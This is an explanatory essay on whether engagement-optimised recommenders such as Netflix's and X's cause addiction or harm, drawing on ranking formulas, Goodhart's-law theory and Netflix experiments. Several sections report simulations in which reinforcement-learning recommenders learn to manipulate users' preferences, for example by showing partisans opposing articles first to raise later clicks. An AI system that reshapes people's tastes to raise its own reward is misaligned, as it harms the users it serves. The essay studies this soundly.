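# Recommender systems as a test of whether optimising engagement produces addictive or harmful content

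## How recommenders are optimised, and the prediction they test

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a large catalogue and ranks them. Such systems produce the rows of titles on Netflix, the related products on Amazon and the feeds on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Amazon launched the first widely known online recommender in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media firms made recommenders central only in the 2010s, as Arvind Narayanan recounts in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Most of these firms train their systems on engagement, meaning measured use such as plays, hours, clicks, purchases or days active.

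A common prediction is that a machine learning system rewarded for engagement will become very good at hooking people and will harm them in the process. Recommenders are the obvious place to test this, because no other learning systems have been optimised for engagement for so long or on so many people. Netflix and Amazon were using recommenders roughly a decade before the social feeds that people usually cite in this debate.

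### From catalogue to ranked list

A recommender has to respond almost instantly, and a full calculation for every item in a large catalogue would take too long, so it works in stages. The first stage, candidate generation, uses a quick, rough method to cut the catalogue to a few hundred or a few thousand items. X, formerly Twitter, draws the candidates for its "For You" feed from posts by accounts the user follows and posts that a retrieval model finds elsewhere on the network. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of X's published code, scoring narrows a few thousand candidates to 50, of which 35 reach the screen.

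In the second stage, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each possible action on each candidate. X's model makes about sixty of these predictions per post, for actions including like, reply, repost, follow the author, mute and report. These models base their predictions on what similar users did with similar items, and nobody programs in a theory of what hooks people. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates more than half a million records of their behaviour.

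The last stage turns the predictions into one number per item and sorts by it:

score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

Mintlify, a documentation site, gives X's formula in this form, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting. Facebook's 2018 formula for "meaningful social interactions" had the same basic form. On a streaming service, the actions might be playing a title, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up. In a shop, they might be clicking, buying and returning an item, with a negative weight for returns. Machine learning supplies the probabilities, but people at the firm choose the weights and so decide what counts as success.

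Few firms publish theirs. X did so in August 2026, in a release that Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* describes, and it has kept changing them since. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists a like at 0.5 points and a copied link at about 20. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a log of the later changes, puts "not interested" at −43.2 in August and −55.72 by early December, with a like up to 0.708 and a copied link still at 20. Take two posts with invented probabilities, a pleasant photograph and a provocative article, and apply both sets of weights:

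| Post | P(like) | P(copy link) | P(not interested) | Score, August weights | Score, December weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Article | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.0030 | 0.085 | 0.054 |

The article's score in August is 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.010 × 20 − 0.0030 × 43.2 = 0.085, which ranks it first. In December the photograph ranks first. The user and the predictions are the same in both columns, so the change in order is due entirely to the weights.

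*A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that X's weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have done. People who divided the 234-point penalty for a report by the 0.5 points for a like were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the score.

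Platforms also adjust the sum. X multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625 and a third by 0.4375, and it cuts the scores of posts from strangers by a quarter. Facebook manually added a bonus for posts from friends and family, which Narayanan reads as a deliberate attempt to counter engagement optimisation for the sake of longer-term satisfaction. Deployed recommenders therefore combine engagement maximisation with adjustments that restrain it, and if one of them turns out to be harmless, those adjustments might be the reason.

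Firms optimise engagement because they have no good way to trace their real goals, such as revenue and customer retention, back to the choice of one item on one evening. They can measure clicks and plays immediately, for every item shown. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that they optimise in place of those goals. Optimising a proxy can go wrong quickly. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and the site filled with misleading and sexualised thumbnails. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, under which a video that someone abandons after a minute counts for one minute.

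### Matrix factorisation, popularity and reinforcement learning

Matrix factorisation is an older method that predicts taste from a few hidden features learned for each user and each item. The data form a table with users as rows, films as columns and ratings in the cells, nearly all of them empty. The method gives each user *u* a short list of numbers *p* and each film *i* a list of the same length *q*, and predicts the rating as p(u,1) × q(i,1) + p(u,2) × q(i,2) and so on. If the two features were "funny" and "informative", for example, the predicted score for someone who likes both might be 1 for a plain comedy and 2 for a funny documentary. A computer adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the known ratings, then uses them to predict the missing ones. The method isn't given genre labels, but with enough data the features it learns correspond to genres. It became famous through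 the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest that Netflix opened in 2006 with 100 million ratings from half a million users. Contestants had to predict how many stars a person would give a film, which is closer to an opinion than to use. Netflix has since moved to a more complex objective.

The popularity baseline is much cruder and shows everyone the same list of last week's most used items. It is still hard to beat because attention is so uneven that a person picked at random is quite likely to want what most people want. Narayanan, for example, cites a finding that the top 20% of a TikTok account's videos collect 76% of its views. The baseline is therefore the natural yardstick for personalisation. If a personalised page brings in a million plays and the popular list would have brought in 950,000, personalisation added 50,000.

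A ranking formula of the kind above usually optimises each screen separately, whereas reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing what to show next, to maximise the total reward over a sequence of screens. That total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. If the reward is days active, the policy might rank a long series above a film that the user is more likely to play tonight, because the series brings the user back tomorrow. Netflix has moved some way towards this approach. Goodpods' *The Netflix Recommender System and Beyond with Justin Basilico*, an interview with the head of its home-page team, describes its move from rating prediction to deep learning, then to contextual bandits (a simpler relative of reinforcement learning that tries items out to learn what works) and reinforcement learning. The worry about hooking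 people is strongest with reinforcement learning, because a policy that plans over weeks could in principle increase its reward by changing what a person likes. Theorists have modelled this possibility formally.

### The prediction and its critics

In May 2019 Vendrov and Nixon set out the prediction in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that Netflix, as well as social media such as the Facebook news feed, the YouTube home page and Twitter, optimises for clicks, time spent and daily users because these are easy to measure, though they correlate only weakly with what users care about. Thousands of engineers work to raise these metrics, using a sizeable share of the world's computing power. The result, they wrote, is "software that is extremely addictive", with damage to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation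 as side effects.

They also tried to estimate the size of the problem. They put use of the big platforms at 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years every year. They then assumed that better-aligned systems would make that time 1% better, which gives a loss of a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov added a note expressing very low confidence in the numbers.

In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the evidence and found four links. Two were news articles, which Shah discounted. The third was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and the fourth was a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, whose findings could just as easily be due to email. Shah was unconvinced either way on whether recommenders were a major problem. Another commenter added that, according to research, people exaggerate the link between digital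 technology and low well-being. Vendrov agreed with Shah about the evidence. According to a note added to the post in October 2021, the case for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", but the post's main argument, that work on recommenders would benefit AI alignment more broadly, did not depend on it.

Shah's broader complaint was that the worry rests on theoretical argument rather than evidence. One reader responded that social media companies have every incentive to spend billions training systems to keep people on their platforms as long as possible, and that this alone seems a good reason for concern. Shah replied that this justified considering the hypothesis but not believing it.

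Shah's argument is the stronger one, leaving aside the confidence with which it is stated, because a company's spending on a recommender is weak evidence of how much the recommender affects users. A firm with hundreds of millions of users can justify a thousand engineers with a gain of a fraction of a percent, so an enormous budget is compatible with a tiny change in how any one person spends an evening. Recommenders also predict what users want less well than their reputation suggests. By Narayanan's figures, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok with only a little over 5%.

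Vendrov and Shah disagreed about what the software can do. Vendrov held that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, then a small but growing share of all recommenders, could already carry out complex and novel sequences of actions towards a goal. Shah thought most systems trained this way simply repeat what worked before, though a few very large game-playing programs might be exceptions. If Shah is right, a recommender will find the content and habits that already keep people engaged, but it will not devise a complex new plan to engage them.

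### Subscriptions, advertising and second thoughts

Ted Sanders, then an engineer on Netflix's recommender, joined the same discussion. Sanders did not know what it would mean to measure whether a recommender is "aligned" with its users, but was certain that people prefer Netflix's and YouTube's picks to random ones. That is surely true, but the popularity baseline would pass the same test. A service funded by advertising earns more from every extra hour of use. Netflix, Sanders wrote, has a financial reason to optimise for subscriptions but not for viewing as such, so it drifts from what people want only if what they pay for does too.

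This difference weakens the prediction for streaming, because people decide more calmly whether to keep paying each month than whether to let the next episode run. But cancellations are rare and slow to arrive, so a subscription firm still needs a quicker signal to train on, and viewing is the obvious one. Netflix has also sold a cheaper plan with advertisements since November 2022, and extra hours on that plan bring in extra money. Amazon is an intermediate case, because it earns little from an afternoon of browsing that ends without a purchase, although sellers pay for prominent placement.

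The reply to Sanders was that people can pay for something and still, on reflection, want less of it. One commenter on *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* had been trying to switch off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the commenter wanted. Sanders agreed that stated and revealed preferences can differ, as when people say they want uplifting documentaries but watch reality crime shows, and asked what to conclude if serving the stated preference made more people cancel. Shah was similarly concerned that a system trained on people's considered judgements might remove all the "unvirtuous" fun and leave something nobody wants to use.

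There is now some evidence of a gap between what users engage with and what they value, at least on social media. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values and compared their algorithmic feeds with posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, apparently because people reply to what annoys them. The result transfers poorly to Netflix, where users can't reply to people they disagree with and few watch hours of a drama because it angers them.

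### Four claims in one

The prediction that optimising engagement produces addictive, harmful content combines four claims, each with its own kind of evidence. Some could be true without the others. For example, a recommender might add hours of viewing that people are glad of, or it might add almost no hours and still make the selection worse.

1. Optimisation raises use a great deal. What matters here is incremental engagement, the use that would not have happened without the recommendation. A count of plays that began on the Netflix home page would mislead, because many of those viewers would have searched for the same show. If the claim holds, Netflix subscribers with the personalised page watch far more than similar subscribers who get the popular list. On Amazon, shoppers who see recommendations end up with much fuller baskets, beyond the batteries they would have bought with the torch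 anyway.

2. More optimisation keeps raising it. Optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a firm pushes its system towards the objective, grows with better models, more data and more candidates to choose from. The fear is of a machine that gets steadily better at this, so a large one-off gain in the year 2000 followed by a plateau would count against it. Netflix could check with a holdback experiment, in which a random group keeps an old version of the system while everyone else receives the updates: the gap in hours should widen year after year. At Amazon each new generation of model should add about as much to sales per visitor as the last one did, or more.

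3. The added use goes against users' own considered wishes. This is the addiction claim proper, and no quantity of hours can establish it, because people also spend more time on things they love. It requires a self-control problem: using something more than one would choose for oneself in advance or on reflection. Netflix viewers would set limits if someone offered them, break the limits, and regret the extra episodes the next morning. Amazon customers would return or regret recommended purchases more often than the ones they went looking for, and some would pay to have the suggestions removed.

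4. The content selected is more harmful. Here the comparison is between what the optimised system shows and what a neutral rule, such as the popularity baseline, would show from the same catalogue. Netflix would steer people towards more brutal or more distressing titles than they would otherwise find, and Amazon towards quack remedies or unsafe goods. Advertising offers a small precedent. Narayanan explains the online ads that feature earwax and toenail fungus as a product of optimising for clicks: so few people click on any advertisement that a morbid 0.1% counts as a success, and the people who recoil leave no mark in the data. A recommender can only select from what is there, however, and Netflix licenses or commissions everything in its catalogue, while YouTube can recommend almost anything that a stranger uploads.

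## Theory and simulation: when maximising engagement would harm users

Formal models can show what would have to be true of users and content for maximising engagement to cause harm, but they can't measure how much harm recommenders do. In the simplest models, a recommender picks the highest-scoring item from a fixed catalogue. Others add a user with poor self-control, or a user whose tastes change with what the recommender shows. The models' predictions range from a modest loss to unlimited harm, almost entirely because their assumptions differ.

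### Picking the most engaging title

Suppose that the engagement a title would get from a particular viewer is E = U + T. U is the title's real value to the viewer. T is temptation, meaning any pull that doesn't come from value, such as a cliffhanger at the end of a dull episode. Measure both from the catalogue average, so that a title picked at random scores zero on each, and suppose that they are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves). A perfect engagement maximiser shows the title with the highest E. The value to expect from a title with a given score is

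expected U = E × var(U) / (var(U) + var(T))

and temptation makes up the rest. The variance measures how much a quantity differs from title to title, so whichever of the two varies more accounts for more of a high score.

The size of the top score depends on the number of titles, n. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies on average m(n) standard deviations above the mean, and m(n) grows slowly, from 1.54 for 10 draws to 3.24 for 1,000. A formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, puts it at 3.77 for 7,000 titles, a plausible catalogue for a large streaming service. The top title's expected value is then

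expected U = m(n) × var(U) / √(var(U) + var(T))

With 7,000 titles, and value having a standard deviation of 1, this gives:

| Standard deviation of temptation | Value of the top title | Temptation of the top title | Share of the best attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.77 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.37 | 0.84 | 89% |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 71% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 6.74 | 45% |

Temptation makes the viewer worse off in every row but the first. Even in the last row, the viewer does far better than with a random title. A larger catalogue would raise both value and temptation.

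The gains also slow down as the catalogue grows. Going from 7,000 titles to a million would raise the top score by only 29%. More accurate estimates help more. A real recommender can only estimate E, and if its estimates have a correlation of r with the true values, the expected top score is r times what it would be with perfect estimates. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore increases engagement by a fifth, about as much as expanding from 7,000 titles to nearly 200,000. But r can't exceed 1, so in this model the prediction that more optimisation keeps raising use eventually fails.

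Independence is the weakest assumption here, since the tricks that make a programme hard to stop may also make it worse. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption for the case where value and temptation are normally distributed. If a is the variance of value, b the variance of temptation and c their covariance, value makes up (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) of a high score. They assume that value varies more than temptation, in which case raising engagement always raises expected value.

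If temptation varies more than value, a + c can be negative. For example, if the standard deviations are 1 for value and 2 for temptation, with a correlation of −0.6, the most engaging of 7,000 titles has an expected value of −0.47, which is worse than a random pick. So maximising engagement can harm users even when value and temptation follow a bell curve, but only if more tempting titles strongly tend to be worse.

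### Fat tails

Extreme values are very rare under a normal distribution. Suppose instead that temptation has a fatter tail, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding any t above 1, and is still independent of value. Its standard deviation is 0.87, which is less than that of value. Yet the most tempting of 7,000 titles will typically score around 20 for temptation, while the most valuable scores under 4 for value. The most engaging title is therefore almost always one of the few most tempting, and its expected value to the viewer is only about 0.2. With a million titles it would be about 0.04, so with this distribution a bigger catalogue makes the pick worse for the viewer.

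Thomas and Kwa (2023) explain the difference in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* When value and temptation are normally distributed, each further step towards an extreme is much rarer than the last, so a high total most likely comes from a fair amount of both. When the distributions are fat-tailed, it more likely comes from a huge amount of one than from large amounts of both. They show that if temptation has a sufficiently fatter tail than value, selecting very strongly for a high total yields no more value than picking at random. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) extended this analysis to language models trained on human feedback.

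El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same pattern when value has an upper limit and temptation has a fat tail. Value rises at first, then drops sharply back towards the average. Their results suggest that even a measure with a correlation of 0.99 with the real goal is unsafe for selecting anything narrower than the top 14% of options. A recommender that picks one title from 7,000 selects the top 0.014%.

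As long as temptation and value are independent, the outcome is never worse than random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a case where they are not independent. In it, temptation has the heaviest tail among the worst items, and optimising harder lowers value without limit. One commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post thought dependence was the more realistic assumption, because a measure usually tracks the goal only in familiar situations.

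None of this work establishes how fat the tails are for real content, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies to find out. For streaming, engagement at least has an upper limit, because a viewer can watch a title for only so many hours in an evening. El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss such a case, which they admit is speculative. Since T = E − U and E is limited, T can be enormous only if U is enormously negative. The danger would then come from titles that are both gripping and terrible for the viewer, if the catalogue contains any.

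### Two selves sharing the remote control

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model how a person decides to keep going. Their user has a reflective self, which cares about value, and an impulsive self, which reacts to the last item. If that item appealed to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next before the reflective self can step in, much as people empty a bowl of crisps at a party. The model makes four assumptions:

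- Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self while its interest lasts, and costs W, the value of spending the time elsewhere.
- After each item, the reflective self is still interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.
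- The reflective self knows these odds, and opens the app only if the session as a whole is worth it.

A session therefore has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The user then stays on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, at a cost of W each, until the impulsive self lets go. Adding the two phases gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

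welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, raising moreishness has these effects:

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

As moreishness rises, sessions triple in length while the user's benefit falls to zero, and then the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare.

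The platform could not detect this from session lengths alone. Suppose it had instead left p at zero and found content with q = 0.8, which holds the reflective self's interest for longer. Sessions would also last five items, as they do at p = 0.75, but welfare would be 10 instead of 1. Even a firm that wanted only to make its users happy could make this mistake if it took watch time as evidence of happiness.

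Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping content is often better too. If v rises with p, as v = 3 + p, some engagement optimisation helps the user, raising welfare slightly from 4 to 4.17 at p = 0.29. Further optimisation hurts the user, and welfare falls to zero at p = 0.85, where sessions last 7.7 items.

More generally, when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while offering less per item. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the second case with a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. On Netflix, the equivalent would be a thriller stretched from six episodes to ten. If nothing in the catalogue is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

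Under the fourth assumption, the reflective self foresees the whole session, so nobody in the model ends up worse off than if the platform didn't exist. Any harm is only relative to a better recommender. Without that foresight, at p = 0.9, a user who wrongly expects to stop on time consumes 11 items and ends up 5 units worse off than if they had stayed away. Experiments on self-control test how well people predict their own use. The model also leaves out addiction in the strict sense, since past use has no effect on what the user wants later.

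*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) generalises this model to a user who can train the algorithm. The user's reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and their impulsive self determines for how long. A user who cares enough about future sessions might turn down a tempting video so that the system offers fewer of them, and the paper analyses how much foresight this takes. Anwar and Hardt have also formalised the split between temptation and long-term interest. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), they found that recommenders can exploit this split by steering people to options with high engagement and low satisfaction.

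Even in a model where users have no impulsive self, extra viewing may or may not benefit them. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, models a better recommender as one that more often shows viewers their own best title instead of the popular default. Any title it shows gets a fixed bonus to its appeal. The better recommender increases viewing only among people who, without the bonus, would rather do something else than watch any title. Engagement figures would be the same whether the bonus represents time saved on searching or only prominence on the screen, but these viewers gain in the first case and in the second watch something slightly worse than their alternative.

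### Recommenders that change what people like

In all the models so far, except the one in which a user trains the algorithm, tastes and the catalogue are fixed. A system that plans ahead could also gain by changing the user, even if that means some loss of engagement now. Three groups have simulated this.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) observed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system can predict clicks more accurately either by getting better at prediction or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. They built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article, and trained a small neural network to predict what each user would click on. In some runs they added population-based training, which trains 20 copies of the network in parallel and regularly replaces the least accurate copies with duplicates of the most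 accurate.

With the added selection step, accuracy rose faster, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed more quickly. The extra drift appeared only in networks with an accuracy above 60%. But Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they built these shifts into the simulation. Seeing a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and users came back more often if they liked the top article. Their finding is that the selection step amplifies the shifts.

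That finding matters because the network itself was short-sighted. In a separate test, Krueger and colleagues gave a learner that counted only its immediate reward a choice between a small gain now and a larger one on the next turn. The learner took the small gain when trained on its own, as intended, but often learned to wait for the larger one under population-based training. A streaming firm that trains short-sighted rankers, but keeps whichever version retains the most subscribers after a few months, runs a similar selection process by hand, so it could end up with a system that changes users' tastes even though no ranker was trained to do so.

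Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that does plan. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. Their simulation had five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that chose 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender earned one point per click and learned by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each choice.

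For the partisan users, the recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it showed mostly articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user by then clicked more often. It didn't use this strategy on the centrist user, because nothing it showed could change that user's preferences.

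Showing a partisan articles from the opposing side first increases total clicks only because of a rule in the simulation: each of these articles makes the user more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a maximum chance of 75%. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. Showing seven right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones therefore loses about 2.1 clicks. If those seven raise the user's chance of clicking a left-wing article to 75%, the 15 left-wing articles that follow bring in 5.25 extra clicks. A recommender that looked only one article ahead would never show the right-wing articles first.

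Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media could increase polarisation, but they simplified the finding heavily. They also tried a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had performed best. It produced about as much engagement. They find this more concerning, because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy when a less harmful one was available. The result is also reassuring, since a firm could forbid the manipulative strategy and lose little engagement. However, the random phase shows partisans some opposing articles, so the alternative isn't entirely free of the polarising effect.

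*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a short-sighted recommender with a planner trained by reinforcement learning, representing a user's taste as a direction, like a compass bearing. The planner achieved more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. But when Carroll and colleagues scored the same choices by the tastes users had started with, the short-sighted system scored 1.99 and the planner −0.08. The planner had moved users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable, and so made them easier to satisfy.

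Adding a penalty for changing users' tastes cut the planner's engagement to 5.28 but raised its score on their original tastes to 6.21. The short-sighted system also changed users' tastes, though less, so a short horizon reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

This result depends on two modelling choices. The simulated users drift towards whatever tastes they expect to be easiest to satisfy, an assumption from economic theory. Carroll and colleagues also arranged the space of tastes so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that not every real setting has that property. A score based on original tastes is also not the same as welfare, because someone who comes to love opera after a year of recommendations would score badly too. Carroll and colleagues partly address this with a second measure, based on the tastes that users would have developed if the recommendations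 had been random. The planner did worse on that measure too, at −1.09 against 2.01.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a toy recommender to connect changing tastes with fat tails. They scored 100,000 candidate algorithms on a simulated user, using a test that underestimated how strongly past recommendations would influence that user's preferences. The test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the real scores, but the algorithm with the highest test score achieved less than 2% of the best real score. Much of this gap comes from the scoring rule, which gives about 100,000 points for a perfect recommendation and about 100 for one that misses by 0.1. Under a gentler rule, a small error about the user would have lowered the score far less.

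### What streaming and shopping have in common with the models

Severe harm in these models requires some combination of fat-tailed temptation, a long planning horizon, users whose tastes change, and an open supply of content. Fat-tailed temptation and open supply go together because an extremely tempting item does damage only if it can get into the catalogue. Streaming looks closer to the normal case, in which the viewer gets a title worse than the best but much better than a random one, because Netflix chooses its own catalogue and a title's engagement has a ceiling. Online marketplaces are more exposed because outside sellers can list a worthless or dangerous product with a very persuasive page, and one purchase can cost a hundred times as much as another. Social feeds are the most exposed because anyone can post.

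Streaming comes closer to meeting the condition on planning, because Netflix has partly moved to reinforcement learning and has an interest in keeping subscribers. A shop that ranks products by the chance of a sale today has a short horizon, though one that optimised a customer's spending over several years would not.

The hardest condition to judge is whether users are changeable enough. The simulated users change within a few dozen recommendations, under rules that ensure the change increases engagement. Real tastes in film also change, but friends, reviews and ageing influence them too, and a recommender would have to find a change that it can cause and that makes the viewer easier to retain. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences happens in practice. In shops, purchases often counteract such a change, because someone who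 has just bought a torch is usually less interested in torches.

The two-selves model requires none of these conditions, only a catalogue in which some items are more moreish than others and a user who can't always stop. A streaming service that starts the next episode automatically fits that description well. Shopping fits it less well, because the reflective self can reconsider before paying and, with a returns policy, again afterwards. For Netflix, then, the most plausible harm in theory is that people watch a few more episodes than they wanted to and go to bed late.

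## Netflix's experiments: how much better recommendations raise viewing

Two figures about Netflix's recommender that have circulated for over a decade come from *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015). Writing as Netflix employees, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that the system influences the choice of about 80% of the hours people stream, while search accounts for the other 20%. They also thought that personalisation and recommendations together save the company more than $1 billion a year. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* still uses the 80% figure, applying it to the first half of 2026, when members watched a record 97 billion hours (Winslow, 2026, *Netflix Viewing Hit Record 97 Billion Hours in First Half of 2026*).

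Research from inside Netflix suggests that the recommendation algorithm causes much less than four-fifths of what people watch there, though its effect is still growing.

### A share of hours is not an effect

The 80% records how people reached a title, so it doesn't measure how much viewing the recommender caused. It includes plays that members would otherwise have found through search. It must also include series that people were already halfway through, because Gomez-Uribe and Hunt treat the Continue Watching row as part of the recommender and attribute only the remaining 20% to search.

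Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, describe how Netflix now estimates the incremental engagement from a single title or row, which is the viewing that would be lost if the recommender replaced it with its next-best choice. A row that carries millions of hours of viewing may add almost nothing if its replacement would have done almost as well. Guo and colleagues estimate these losses from logs of past recommendations, some of which Netflix randomises. They checked the estimates against 11 A/B tests (experiments that randomly give different groups of users different versions of a product) in which Netflix actually removed rows. The estimates explained 82% of the variation in the measured losses.

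Gomez-Uribe and Hunt had already found that many of the changes they tested increased viewing from one part of the page without detectably increasing total viewing, in some cases because viewing shifted there from other parts.

The $1 billion figure does describe an effect, but the paper gives little support for it beyond an argument about cancellations. The paper reports that only a low single-digit percentage of subscribers left each month, many of them because a payment had failed, and that years of work on personalisation had cut that rate by several percentage points. It doesn't show how the effect of personalisation was separated from that of other changes over those years, such as the move from posting DVDs to streaming. The figure also concerns keeping subscribers, who can stay without watching any more than before.

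Improvements in retention are hard to detect. At a retention rate of 50%, a test needs about two million members in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Netflix therefore also judges its algorithms by viewing time, which Gomez-Uribe and Hunt found was strongly correlated with retention. Netflix follows the test results when they conflict with human judgement. In one case, people thought a list of titles similar to *House of Cards* looked more relevant than a more popularity-driven list, but the second list did better in the test. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025), a later Netflix paper, warns that a change can raise a proxy such as engagement without raising retention, even when the two are strongly correlated.

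### Swapping the recommender in a model

The ideal way to measure what personalisation adds would be to give some subscribers the popular list for a few months, but that would be expensive and annoy customers. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) simulated it instead in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They used 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American users, choosing from about 7,000 titles.

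In their model, each user chooses one title a day or watches nothing. Every title has an appeal:

appeal = taste match + recommendation bonus + random element

The taste match works much like matrix factorisation, except that the model works out the user's features from their viewing history, so they change as the user watches. The bonus applies only to titles that Netflix recommends, and its size depends on the title and on its position: the large banner, the top 25 recommendations or the top 100. Writing v for the appeal without the random element, the chance of choosing title j is

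P(j) = exp(v_j) / (1 + Σ exp(v_k))

where the sum covers all titles and the 1 stands for doing something else. Suppose there are only two titles, with v = −1 for A and v = −2 for B, and that a recommendation adds 1:

| Netflix recommends | Chance of playing A | Chance of playing B | Chance of playing anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24% | 9% | 33% |
| B | 21% | 21% | 42% |
| A | 47% | 6% | 53% |

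Recommending B makes it 12 percentage points more likely to be played, but the chance of playing anything rises by only 9 points, because some of the new plays of B replace plays of A. Recommending A, the better match, raises total viewing more.

The bonus is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway, so recommended titles would get more plays even if recommendations had no effect. Zielnicki and colleagues control for the information the recommender has about each user and title, and treat the remaining differences in what people see as chance. This is reasonable up to a point, since Netflix deliberately adds some randomness to learn what people like.

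A five-week experiment also tested the model. Netflix assigned users to eight groups of about a million each and showed each group more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, and fewer from others. The experiment measured how many of the plays lost by the demoted titles went to each other title and how many were not replaced by any viewing. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results and explained 73% of the variation.

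That is a good result for a model of taste, but the experiment changed the visibility of titles no more than Netflix's routine tests do. Replacing every recommendation on the page is a far bigger change, so the experiment supports the model only for systems close to the current one. The figures for a completely different system are extrapolations.

Engagement here means the chance that a user plays anything for at least a preset number of minutes on a given day. The table shows how it would change under three simpler recommenders, using a hypothetical subscriber who now watches on 20 days a month as an example. The last column gives a standard index of concentration, which is the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles. It rises as viewing shifts to fewer titles.

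| Recommendations | Days with a play | The 20-day subscriber | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | – | 20 days | – |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | 19.2 days | +37.5% |
| Same popular titles for everyone | −12% | 17.6 days | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | 16.8 days | −2.5% |

Even with random recommendations, people would watch on 84% of the days they watch now. They could still search, and the simulation doesn't change the Continue Watching row. The 80% figure is in hours and the 16% drop is in days, but using the same unit for both would not close a gap that large.

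Compared with the popular list, personalisation adds about two and a half days a month for the subscriber in the table. That increase is worth a lot of money to Netflix, but it is well below what one would expect if the system had learned to override people's plans for the evening.

Matrix factorisation, a fairly simple method, provides 8 of the 12 points gained by moving from the popular list to the current system, and newer methods add the other 4. Matrix factorisation also concentrates viewing on far fewer titles than the current system does. Aridor suggests in Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) that recommenders in general may have had this problem ten years ago.

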